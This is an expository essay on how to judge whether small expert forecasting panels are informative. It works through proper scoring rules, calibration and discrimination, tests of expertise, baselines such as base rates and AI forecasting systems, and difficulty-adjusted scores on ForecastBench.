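# Evaluating whether small expert forecasting panels are informative

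## What it means for a forecast to be informative

An expert forecasting panel is a small group of specialists who each put a probability on the same set of future events. Economists have long polled such groups about growth and inflation, and more recently organisers have begun to ask them about milestones in artificial intelligence. Suppose a panel gives an event a 70% chance, and a reader had thought the chance was about 50%. The reader should perhaps move all the way to 70% if the specialists know something, but should not move at all if they are guessing. The reader can't tell which is true from the forecast alone, and the most direct way to find out is to compare the panel's past forecasts with what happened.

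That comparison needs questions with definite answers. Two people could look back on the same year and disagree about whether measles "got worse" in the United States. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give a question that avoids this problem in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*: will the measles cases that the CDC, the US public health agency, reports for 2025 reach at least 2,000 by December 31? The threshold, source and deadline are the *resolution criteria*, and a question has *resolved* once someone has used them to settle its answer. Even carefully drafted questions sometimes can't be resolved. An expert who checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions by hand found three with no answer that anyone could establish, one of them because a government shutdown had stopped the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that such failures affect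 about 4% of their own questions and about 8% of those on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

A *panel* is a chosen group of people who each forecast the same questions, and the *aggregate* is a single forecast that combines theirs, usually the median or the mean. Suppose eight AI specialists answer twenty yes/no questions, each about whether an AI system will reach a stated milestone, such as a given score on a given test, by a given date. The aggregate is 70% on every question. The alternative, which needs no panel, is to answer 50% every time. These numbers are invented and tidier than any real panel's, but they are simple enough to show exactly what we can and can't learn from twenty answers.

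### Informative compared with what?

A forecast is informative for a reader who can give better probabilities with it than without it, so its informativeness depends on what the reader already believes. Even an excellent panel forecast would be uninformative to a reader who already believes everything the panel believes, for the same reasons. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) builds a formal measure on this idea. It starts from the forecast of someone who knows only how often each outcome occurs in general, and calculates how much closer to the outcomes that person could get by making the best possible use of the forecast being tested. A score of zero means that the forecast adds nothing useful to what that person already knows.

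A claim that a panel is informative may mean any of three things, depending on how much information the speaker assumes as a starting point.

The least demanding claim is that the panel beats ignorance, which for a yes/no question means answering 50%. A forecaster can do this with very little knowledge and no idea which events will happen. Of the 1,494 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set that resolved yes or no, 29% resolved yes. Someone who knew only that rate and answered 29% to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.207 (the squared gap between probability and outcome, averaged over questions; lower is better), against 0.25 for answering 50%.

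Beating a *baseline* is harder. A baseline is a forecast that anybody could produce with almost no effort, such as the base rate above or the assumption that nothing will change, and even professionals with good data don't always beat one. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2010), in *Predicting Inflation*, compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of economists about the US economy, with simple no-change forecasts. The economists did better at estimating inflation for the quarter already under way, but beyond that quarter the no-change forecasts did as well. Pohle tested the same survey's forecasts of inflation and growth against autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own recent values, and found that the economists clearly did better. The two studies differ in method and in what they score, so they don't strictly conflict, but they show that a claim that a panel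 "beats the baseline" means little without knowing which baseline was used.

The most valuable claim, for a reader who already has the baseline, is that the panel adds something to it. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, test for this with a regression. They take a run of past quarters and fit the actual change in US output to the changes that two rival forecasts predicted. With a panel and a baseline as the rivals, the equation reads

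actual change = α + β × (panel's predicted change) + γ × (baseline's predicted change) + error.

If β is zero, the panel's forecast adds no information beyond the constant α and the baseline. Otherwise it does, and β is also a reasonable guide to how far to move, because it is the weight given to the panel's forecast alongside the baseline. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to a yes/no event, whether the US economy is in recession, by putting both forecasts into a probit model, a regression whose output is a probability.

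A forecast can add to the baseline without beating it. As Fair (2018) points out in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, a forecast can have larger errors than its rival and still contain useful independent information, which a plain comparison of errors will miss. Fair used the regression to compare forecasts from DSGE models, the large theory-based models that many central banks use, with forecasts based only on past values. For real output, the DSGE forecasts contained information that the past-value forecasts lacked, and the past-value forecasts added almost nothing. For the price level the result was reversed, and in two of the four sets of forecasts the DSGE models had a negative weight.

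A forecast can be informative even if it receives a negative weight. Fair and Shiller give an example. Early in a quarter, the best possible forecast is X₁, and by mid-quarter, news has made it X₁ + X₂. A mid-quarter survey polls many economists, only a third of whom have used the news, so its average is X₁ + X₂/3. Three times the survey average minus twice the early forecast equals X₁ + X₂, the best forecast available. The early forecast has a weight of −2, but it helps because it lets the reader correct for the survey's dilution of the news. The same dilution occurs in the mean of a panel where two members have relevant information and six don't.

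A forecast can also beat a baseline but add nothing in the regression's sense. For example, the eight specialists gave each of their 20 milestones a 70% chance of arriving on time. If 14 do, 70% was a better forecast than 50%, and a reader who started at 50% would have gained by adopting it. But identical forecasts couldn't help the reader distinguish the milestones that would arrive on time from those that wouldn't, and a constant fitted afterwards would do just as well.

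### Accuracy, calibration and other lookalikes

Accuracy is the property of a forecast most easily confused with informativeness. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but tells no one anything new. Any accuracy score depends partly on how predictable the events were. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) shows that a forecaster's expected squared error is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The other depends on how far the forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones. Scores can therefore rank forecasters who answer the same questions, but a good score without a comparison may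 only mean that the questions were easy.

*Calibration* is easily mistaken for informativeness. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who always states the base rate is calibrated but tells the reader nothing new. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions are useful. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can even guarantee calibration in the long run without knowing anything about the weather, by following a suitable procedure.

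The 50% forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. (The technical literature calls it "resolution" or "refinement".) Forecasts can discriminate without being calibrated. Somebody who said 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones would be miscalibrated, but a reader who noticed the pattern could turn those numbers into perfect forecasts. Pohle describes a forecaster who knows which way a quantity will deviate from its average and always reports the opposite, which is very informative to a reader who has caught on. But no relabelling can make a forecast that never varies informative. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) defines a calibrated forecast as the best estimate given some body of information, so a forecast can be calibrated even if it draws on very little information.

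Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in the Survey of Professional Forecasters for either the current quarter or the next one, although accuracy fell sharply between the two. The drop came entirely from weaker discrimination, because the economists knew much less about the next quarter and made suitably cautious forecasts for it. Checking calibration alone would not have revealed this change.

A forecast can be confident without being informative. Someone who chooses each forecast by tossing a coin, announcing 99% for heads and 1% for tails, is extremely confident but gives no information about the outcome. Forecast verifiers call this tendency towards extreme values *sharpness*. The CAWCR guide notes that sharpness is a property of the forecast alone, so a sharp forecast can still be wrong.

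Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it looks. Fair and Shiller compared two commercial forecasting firms, DRI and WEFA, and could hardly distinguish their forecasts. They explained that the firms used very similar information, so the second forecast contained little that was independent of the first. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes an example with two calibrated experts. One gives rain a chance of 1/3 during the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 during the last third. The other gives it a chance of 2/3 during the first third and 1/3 after that. They agree on 1/3 in the middle third, but it never rains then, because both experts can be calibrated only if the frequency of rain is 2/3 in the first third, 0 in the second, and 2/3 in the last. Together, the experts had enough information to rule out rain in the middle third, but averaging their forecasts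 would still give a chance of 1/3.

A forecast can be informative without changing a decision. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happens, from its value, which is the benefit people get by acting on it. Informativeness is an aspect of quality. Aldous and Bruss consider a couple who must choose months ahead between an outdoor and an indoor wedding. Suppose the two venues are equally good when the chance of rain is 40%. A forecast that properly raises the couple's estimate from 10% to 30% has informed them, but they will still marry outdoors. Another couple with a threshold of 20% would move indoors. This is a reason to prefer a forecast with finer distinctions even when one can't say in advance who will use it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly favors more refined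 predictions over a constant base rate because they let people fit decisions to their own stakes.

### Few experts, few questions

A panel can be small in two ways. It may have few experts, in which case the aggregate depends a good deal on who they are; with eight members, one outlier can noticeably shift the mean. Or few of its questions may have resolved, which leaves little evidence for judging the aggregate. Recruiting more experts helps only with the first problem. If eighty specialists answer the same twenty questions, they produce 1,600 forecasts, but there are still only twenty outcomes to score them against.

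Each of those answers is only weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Bosse and colleagues note that a forecaster gives a probability but each question resolves only once, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% from a bad 60%. Aldous and Bruss report a calculation for a 100-question tournament in which one forecaster's probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points and the other's by 20. The better forecaster wins only about 75% of the time. Even with roughly 1,500 questions, Bosse and colleagues could only narrow the Brier score of the AI model GPT-5 to between 0.141 and 0.157. With twenty questions of the same kind, that range would be nearly nine times as wide, roughly 0.08 to 0.22, and would include the 0.207 scored by the person who answers 29% to every question.

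The *null hypothesis* is the possibility that a statistical test is meant to rule out. For the panel of eight specialists, it is that the baseline is right and each milestone independently has a 50% chance of arriving on time. Suppose that 14 of the 20 milestones arrive on time, exactly the 70% that the panel forecast. Is that enough to reject the null hypothesis?

The *standard error* is the amount by which a figure typically varies by chance from one sample to the next. For the share of yes answers among twenty even-odds questions, it is about 11 percentage points. The observed 70% is 20 points above the 50% that the null hypothesis predicts, or a bit less than two standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. A more exact measure is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is very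 commonly misread as the probability that the baseline is right. Twenty fair coins show 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time, so the p-value here is 0.058. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The panel's result just misses that threshold, even though its forecast matched the outcome exactly. Fifteen yes answers would have met it, with a p-value of 0.021.

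A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the specialists give every milestone a 70% chance and are exactly right. The test detects a difference from a coin flip only if 15 or more of the 20 milestones happen, which has a probability of about 42%. So a reader who applies the usual standard to twenty resolved questions will, more often than not, fail to distinguish a correct panel from a coin flip. Recruiting more specialists doesn't change that probability.

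## Scoring rules and calibration

Counting on-time milestones was enough to test the eight specialists only because they gave every milestone the same 70% probability. Most panels vary their forecasts from question to question, and a count can't show whether they gave higher probabilities to the events that happened. A *scoring rule* turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and a forecaster's score is the average of those numbers over all resolved questions.

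### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is (x − q)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The scale varies between publications. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, and reverse the sign so that higher is better, so a 50% forecast scores −0.5.

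The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and 50% scores −0.69 either way.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines, which Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out. Let p be the true probability of the event. The forecaster scores (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

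p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Aldous and Bruss describe the expected squared error of a forecast q, for an event with probability p, as the sum of two parts. The first, p(1 − p), comes from chance and doesn't depend on q. The second, (q − p)², comes from being wrong about the probability and is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is p therefore expects to do best by forecasting p.

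If every milestone has a 70% chance of being met, the specialists' 70% forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.21, all of it due to chance. The coin flip's 50% forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, which adds only 0.2², or 0.04, per question, for an expected score of 0.25. By comparison, luck can change the score of a single 70% forecast by 0.40.

Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so would expect a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Announcing 100% would lower the expected gap to 0.30, so the rule would encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

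Organisers can also undermine a proper rule by how they reward forecasters. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster in third place has a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities, and the leader has a reason to play safe. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, admits to playing safe in a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York. When he was leading with a few matches to go, he submitted much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Organisers can avoid the problem by collecting all forecasts in advance, or by paying in proportion to the score.

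Under these rules, the average forecast of a group scores better than its members do on average, as MacKay notes. Suppose four of the specialists say 60% and four say 80%. If the event happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.10, but their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.50 and 0.49. The mean scores better in both cases because of the algebra of squares, and it would do so even if all eight had picked their numbers at random. So a panel's mean outscoring its typical member is not evidence of expertise.

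### One surprise in twenty questions

The two rules differ most on events that a forecaster thought very unlikely. Suppose the panel gives each of 19 milestones a 70% chance of arriving on time and gives the twentieth a 2% chance. Fourteen of the 19 arrive on time. The table shows average scores over all twenty questions for the panel and for someone who answers 50% to every question.

| The milestone with a 2% forecast | Brier score, panel | Brier score, 50% | Log score, panel | Log score, 50% |
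|---|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't arrive | 0.186 | 0.250 | −0.552 | −0.693 |
| arrives | 0.234 | 0.250 | −0.746 | −0.693 |

If the unlikely milestone is not reached, the panel does better on both the Brier score and the log score. If it is reached, the panel still does better on the Brier score but worse on the log score, so the ranking depends on which rule is used. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) make the general point in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that one forecast can beat another under one proper scoring rule and lose to it under a different one.

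The Brier score on a question can't exceed 1, so no single answer can add more than 0.05 to an average over twenty questions. The log score has no such limit, so a forecast of 0% for something that then happens gives an overall score of minus infinity, however good the forecaster's other answers were. MacKay's department switched to log scores after 2014, and some players who staked everything towards the end of a tournament finished with minus infinity.

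One argument for the log score's harsher penalties near 0% and 100% is that errors of the same size in percentage points can differ in seriousness. Saying 2% when the true chance is 10% understates the risk by a factor of five, which is a much more serious mistake than saying 42% when the true chance is 50%. Both forecasts are off by 8 percentage points, so both have an expected Brier loss of 0.0064 relative to forecasting the true chance. On the log score, the expected losses are 0.084 for the first and 0.013 for the second.

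Which treatment is better depends on who will use the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in terms of people who act when a probability exceeds their own threshold, like the couple who would marry indoors if the chance of rain were above 40%. The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight. The log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 2% counts almost thirteen times as much as one of 50%. Readers who worry about rare disasters therefore have good reason to prefer the log score.

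With twenty questions, evaluators will have to accept that one outcome may decide the result. An event correctly forecast at 2% still happens one time in fifty. If a panel correctly gives a 2% chance to each of twenty independent events, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them happens. It seems wise to choose the scoring rule before any questions resolve, and to publish the other score as well.

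### Quantities and dates

Panels often forecast a number or a date by spreading probability over the possible values. The usual score for such a forecast is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. Suppose the question is when a milestone will arrive. For any date y, the forecast implies a probability F(y) that the milestone will have arrived by then. This is a yes/no forecast with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds up those Brier scores over all dates:

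CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

Here x is the date when the milestone arrives, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. Gneiting and Raftery also express the CRPS as the average distance between the forecast and the outcome minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast names a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can compare people who give a range with people who give one number.

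Suppose one specialist spreads the probability evenly over the next four years, and another names the midpoint, two years from now. If the milestone arrives after one year, the even spread is on average 1.25 years from the outcome. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws from the spread, 0.67 years, gives a score of 0.58 years. The single date scores 1 year. If the milestone arrives after exactly two years, the single date scores 0 and the even spread scores 0.33 years. When the even spread correctly describes the uncertainty, its expected score is 0.67 years, against 1 year for the single date.

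Forecasters can use the log score for dates too, but it gives no credit for near misses. A forecast that puts almost all its probability a month from the true date may score as badly as one that puts it a decade away. Nobody can calculate the CRPS until the milestone arrives, which is a practical drawback for slow-moving questions. Until then, a reader can use the Brier score to check the yes/no forecasts that the panel implied for dates already past.

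### Splitting the score

The formula p(1 − p) + (q − p)² contains the true probability, which nobody ever finds out. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split an actual Brier score using observed frequencies instead. First, sort the questions into bins, so that every question in a bin has the same forecast. Let bin k contain N_k questions with the forecast q_k, and let f_k be the share of them that resolved yes. Over all N questions, the share that resolved yes is f. Then

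Brier score = f(1 − f) + (1/N) Σ N_k (q_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ N_k (f_k − f)².

The term f(1 − f) is the *uncertainty* in the questions, which is the same for everyone who answers them. The sum of the squared gaps between q_k and f_k measures calibration error. The subtracted sum measures discrimination, since it grows as the frequency of events differs more between bins.

In the table below, four forecasters answer the same twenty questions, 14 of which resolve yes. Two of the forecasters rate the same ten questions as more likely than the rest to resolve yes. Nine of those ten resolve yes, as do five of the other ten.

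| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all twenty | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all twenty | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the likelier ten, 50% on the others | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 60% on the likelier ten, 40% on the others | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The person who says 60% and 40% has a slightly worse Brier score than the one who always says 70%, but a reader could lower that score to 0.17 by replacing each 60% with 90% and each 40% with 50%. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that uncertainty minus discrimination, which they call the refinement score, is the best score anyone could get by relabelling the bins, and that the same relabelling is best under every proper rule.

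Experts' calibration errors can be very large. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock's results for ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to favorable developments that happened 15% of the time. Pessimists gave a 70% chance to unfavorable ones that happened 12% of the time. If we treat each group's forecasts as a single bin, the optimists' Brier score is about 0.38 and the pessimists' about 0.44. Both would have done much better by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

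With only twenty questions, however, the estimates of calibration error and discrimination are unreliable and tend to be too high. MacKay illustrates the decomposition with five bins, for forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Twenty questions would leave about four in each. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some error in the 90% bin, because the share of four questions that resolve yes can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With four questions in each bin and every forecast equal to the true probability, the expected calibration error is still 0.0425, slightly more than the table shows for someone who answered 50% to everything.

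Luck inflates discrimination in the same way. If all twenty events have a 70% chance and a forecaster who knows nothing sorts them at random into five bins of four, more events will happen in some bins than in others by chance, and the expected discrimination is 0.042. This is as high as the table shows for the two forecasters who could tell which events were more likely.

The problem is worst if a panel gives twenty different probabilities for twenty questions. Each question then has its own bin, every f_k is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the maximum possible discrimination regardless of what the panel forecast. Using fewer, wider bins reduces the distortion, but the formula is no longer exact because unequal forecasts share a bin. The overall Brier score doesn't depend on bins, so it is more trustworthy for a short record.

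### Testing calibration

The statistician David Spiegelhalter devised a calibration test that also avoids bins. If a forecast of q is right, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q). The difference between the actual score and this expectation works out as (x − q)(1 − 2q). The test adds up those differences and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if every forecast were right and the questions were independent:

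z = Σ (x − q)(1 − 2q) / √[Σ (1 − 2q)² q(1 − q)].

For a calibrated forecaster who answers many questions, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Analysts usually reject calibration when z is outside this range.

If a panel gives each of twenty milestones a 70% chance and 14 happen, z is 0. If only ten happen, z is 1.95 and the panel still narrowly passes. When every milestone really has an even chance, the test detects that the panel's 70% is wrong only 41% of the time, so passing it with twenty questions is weak evidence of calibration.

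Some errors also can't be detected with z, however many questions there are. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on ten questions, nine of which resolve yes, and 30% on ten others, five of which resolve yes. Both sets of forecasts were 20 points too low. But the first ten contribute −0.8 to the sum and the other ten 0.8, so z is exactly 0, and it would still be 0 for two thousand questions in the same proportions. The test is much more sensitive to overconfidence and underconfidence than to a tendency to give probabilities that are all too high or all too low. A forecast of 50% contributes nothing to z, because 1 − 2q is zero.

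### Passing tests without knowledge

Asking more questions would make miscalibration easier to detect, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could still guarantee calibration in the long run. Foster and Vohra proved this in 1998 for someone who forecasts rain each day, sees that day's weather before making the next forecast, and may choose forecasts partly at random. Such a forecaster can use a method that, given enough days, will almost certainly bring the calibration error as close to zero as desired. This holds for any weather, even if an opponent controls it and knows the method and everything that has happened so far, but not the outcome of that day's random choice.

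The random choice is essential because an opponent who knew each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, making every forecast badly wrong. But only a little randomness is necessary. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives a method that chooses randomly between two nearly identical forecasts, so the opponent knows everything about the forecast except its last digit.

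Foster and Vohra's proof in their 2011 review treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather and tries to make the calibration error large. If the opponent had to announce the odds for each day's weather in advance, given everything that had happened before, the forecaster could copy those odds, rounded to the nearest percent or so, and have a very small calibration error in the long run. The minimax theorem, which applies to finite games between two players with opposed interests, shows that a player can guarantee as good a result by choosing a suitable random strategy first as by responding to the opponent's announced random strategy. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected calibration error small whatever the weather.

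Foster and Hart's 2026 paper extends the guarantee from the Brier score to every proper scoring rule with bounded scores, which excludes the log score. In their earlier work on what they call "calibeating", they conclude that readers should judge expertise by the Brier score, which also reflects refinement, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error small.

The theorem has limited relevance to a small panel because its guarantee becomes useful only after many forecasts and depends on regular feedback. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error from such strategies shrinks in general only in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Specialists who answer all twenty questions on the same day can't learn from earlier outcomes, so the guarantee doesn't apply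 to them.

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a very wide class of tests can't reliably expose an ignorant forecaster. As Foster and Vohra explain, his theorem covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and has a high probability, say 95%, of passing anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can then randomize their forecasts so that they have at least a 95% chance of passing, however the events turn out. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the tester picks it from a set of tests that all meet these conditions, because a random mixture of such tests meets them too.

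A one-day test shows why the result holds. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain has to pass whether it rains or not, because 50% might have been the true probability and the test must almost never fail someone who states the truth. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore pass by saying 50%. Sandroni's proof extends this to any number of days with another minimax argument.

Requiring a test to pass a true expert whatever the true process may be is very demanding, and a reader might reasonably drop the requirement. Colin Stewart shows that effective tests generally exist if the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are plausible and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a true expert. The strategies that Sandroni's theorem proves exist may also be extremely hard to compute. Foster and Vohra describe a test, due to Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that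 runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The theorems still undermine the argument that a panel must know something because it passed a test, even though a panel of economists is very unlikely to use such a strategy.

### Comparing forecasters

Proper scoring rules don't avoid the difficulty when there is only one forecaster, because a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Foster and Vohra point out that a tester would need to know the best achievable log score in advance to judge a lone forecaster by it. But if two forecasters answer the same questions, p(1 − p) cancels when we subtract one expected score from the other.

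*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test for two experts, only one of whom knows the true probabilities. The test identifies the informed expert with any desired reliability in a fixed, finite time, and it requires no prior knowledge of the process. Sandroni's result relies on the fact that a lottery over several possible processes is itself a process, whose probabilities an ignorant forecaster can announce. This strategy fails against a rival who knows which process the lottery selected, because the rival's forecasts will fit the outcomes better than the lottery's probabilities do.

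The natural way to compare two forecasters is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability one gave to the whole sequence of outcomes divided by the probability the other gave it. *A cardinal comparison of experts* sets out three axioms that a comparison should satisfy and finds that essentially only one test, closely related to the likelihood ratio, satisfies them. The test identifies the informed expert in finite time if the two sets of forecasts differ enough.

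For independent questions, the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Suppose specialists give each of 20 milestones a 70% chance, and 14 are reached. The likelihood ratio between their forecasts and a forecast of 50% for every milestone is (0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶, or about 5.2. A reader who began by thinking that either 70% or 50% was right, with equal probability, should now be about 84% confident in the specialists' forecast. If only ten had been reached, the ratio would have been about 5.7 in favor of 50%.

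Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. A forecaster who always says 50% in a place where it rains every other day would fail this test against a better-informed rival, because it always rains on the days when the rival says 100%. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and that false experts will fail on all but a small set of possible processes.

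Comparing experts is only a partial solution, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee requires one of them to know the truth. If none does, ignorant forecasters acting independently can all pass a test meant to identify the one who knows, according to a result by Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni that Foster and Vohra report. The 84% figure similarly assumes that either 70% or 50% is exactly right. If the true chance of each milestone were 60%, the specialists and the coin flip would both be wrong by 10 points, and the ratio of 5.2 would be almost entirely luck.

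## The baselines a panel must beat

How much beating a baseline shows about a panel's skill depends on how good the baseline was and whether someone could have used it at the time. The baselines below run roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, though the order varies with the subject. For inflation beyond the current quarter, for example, a no-change forecast did as well as professional economists.

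### From a coin flip to an AI system

The weakest baseline is a forecast of 50% on every yes/no question, or an even spread of probability over the possible values of a quantity. A panel that beats the 50% forecast may know only that most proposed events don't happen by their deadlines. For quantities, the question writer can make the baseline as weak as they like by widening the range of possible values. An even spread over the next fifty years is much easier to beat than one over the next five.

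A *historical base rate* is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Beating it shows that the panel knows something about the particular events in question, as long as the rate comes from cases that had resolved before the panel answered. A rate calculated afterwards from the outcomes being forecast is the best possible constant forecast for them, and nobody could have known it in advance.

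Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, shows how much this hindsight can improve a score. Grilo forecast each of 1,372 yes/no Metaculus questions using Laplace's rule of succession, (1 + number resolved yes)/(2 + number resolved), counting only questions in the same categories that had already resolved. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. About 34% of the questions resolved yes, and someone who had known that from the start would have scored 0.224 by forecasting 34% every time.

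The *no-change* baseline assumes that whatever is true today will still be true on the resolution date. It is very strong for some questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. A panel that beats this baseline has some ability to tell when things will change. But the baseline is weak for anything that has been growing steadily, such as AI test scores, because few informed people would expect the growth to stop on the day of the forecast.

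For those questions, the better baseline is a *continued trend*. Beating it requires knowing when progress will speed up or slow down. But the analyst has to choose a starting date, a curve and a scale. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) extended a straight line to estimate when AI systems would forecast as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The line reached parity in March 2027 with Brier scores and in May 2027 with a rescaled version of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, well before either date but inside both 95% ranges. An evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the outcome can make a panel look better or worse than it was.

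A panel that beats the *educated public* has shown that its expertise, or at least its effort, improves its forecasts. Averaging alone improves a score, so a fair test compares the mean of eight specialists with the mean of eight members of the public, not with one typical member.

An *open crowd* or a *market* is harder to beat, because people who know something can choose to join and can respond to news. Beating it suggests that the panel has information or judgment that those people lacked. The date of the price matters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a forum analysis, compared market prices from two dates on 3,175 resolved questions. The earlier prices had a Brier score of 0.084, and prices from ten days later scored 0.077. If the panel answered on the earlier date, only the earlier price is a fair baseline. Panel members who can see the price can also copy it, and so match a strong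 baseline without telling the reader anything new.

The newest cheap baseline is an *AI forecasting system*, typically one or more language models that search for information and combine several forecasts. Beating a good one shows that the panel provides something a reader couldn't get by asking a machine. The system must forecast before the questions resolve. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, warn that developers' estimates of when a model's training data ends may be wrong, so a model tested on old questions may already have seen the answers. An evaluator can also make the baseline too weak by using an outdated model or one without access to the news.

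### Skill scores and question difficulty

The usual way to express a win over a baseline is the *skill score*,

skill = 1 − S/S_ref,

where S is the panel's Brier score and S_ref is the baseline's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast that ties with the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The specialists' 0.21 against the coin flip's 0.25 gives a skill of 0.16. Against the base rate calculated afterwards, which was also 70%, the same forecasts have a skill of 0, so a skill score means nothing until we know the baseline.

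Skill scores become very unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect, because S_ref is then close to zero. Suppose twenty questions ask whether a sports record will survive the month. The baseline gives 99% each time and the panel gives 97%. If all twenty records survive, the baseline scores 0.0001 and the panel 0.0009, so the panel's skill is −8. If one record is broken, the scores are 0.0491 and 0.0479, and the panel's skill is +0.02. A single outcome causes this change even though the forecasts differ by only two percentage points on each question. For questions like these, reporting the difference between the scores is safer.

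Raw scores from different question sets can't be compared directly. A forecaster who is off by 20 points on events with a 95% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0875, which looks much better than the 0.25 expected for someone who knows the exact probabilities of events with a 50% chance. A skill score only partly solves this, because dividing the raw score by that of a base-rate forecast corrects for how often the events happened but not for how predictable they were.

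ForecastBench, a continuing test of human and AI forecasters, now compares forecasters who answered different questions. Karger and colleagues originally asked people and AI models the same 200 questions, so their raw scores were comparable. New models have since answered new questions every two weeks, but the superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues therefore introduced a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*, which estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from every forecaster's score on it.

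Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. For these, the difficulty estimate comes from a regression that splits each score into three parts:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + bⱼ + error.

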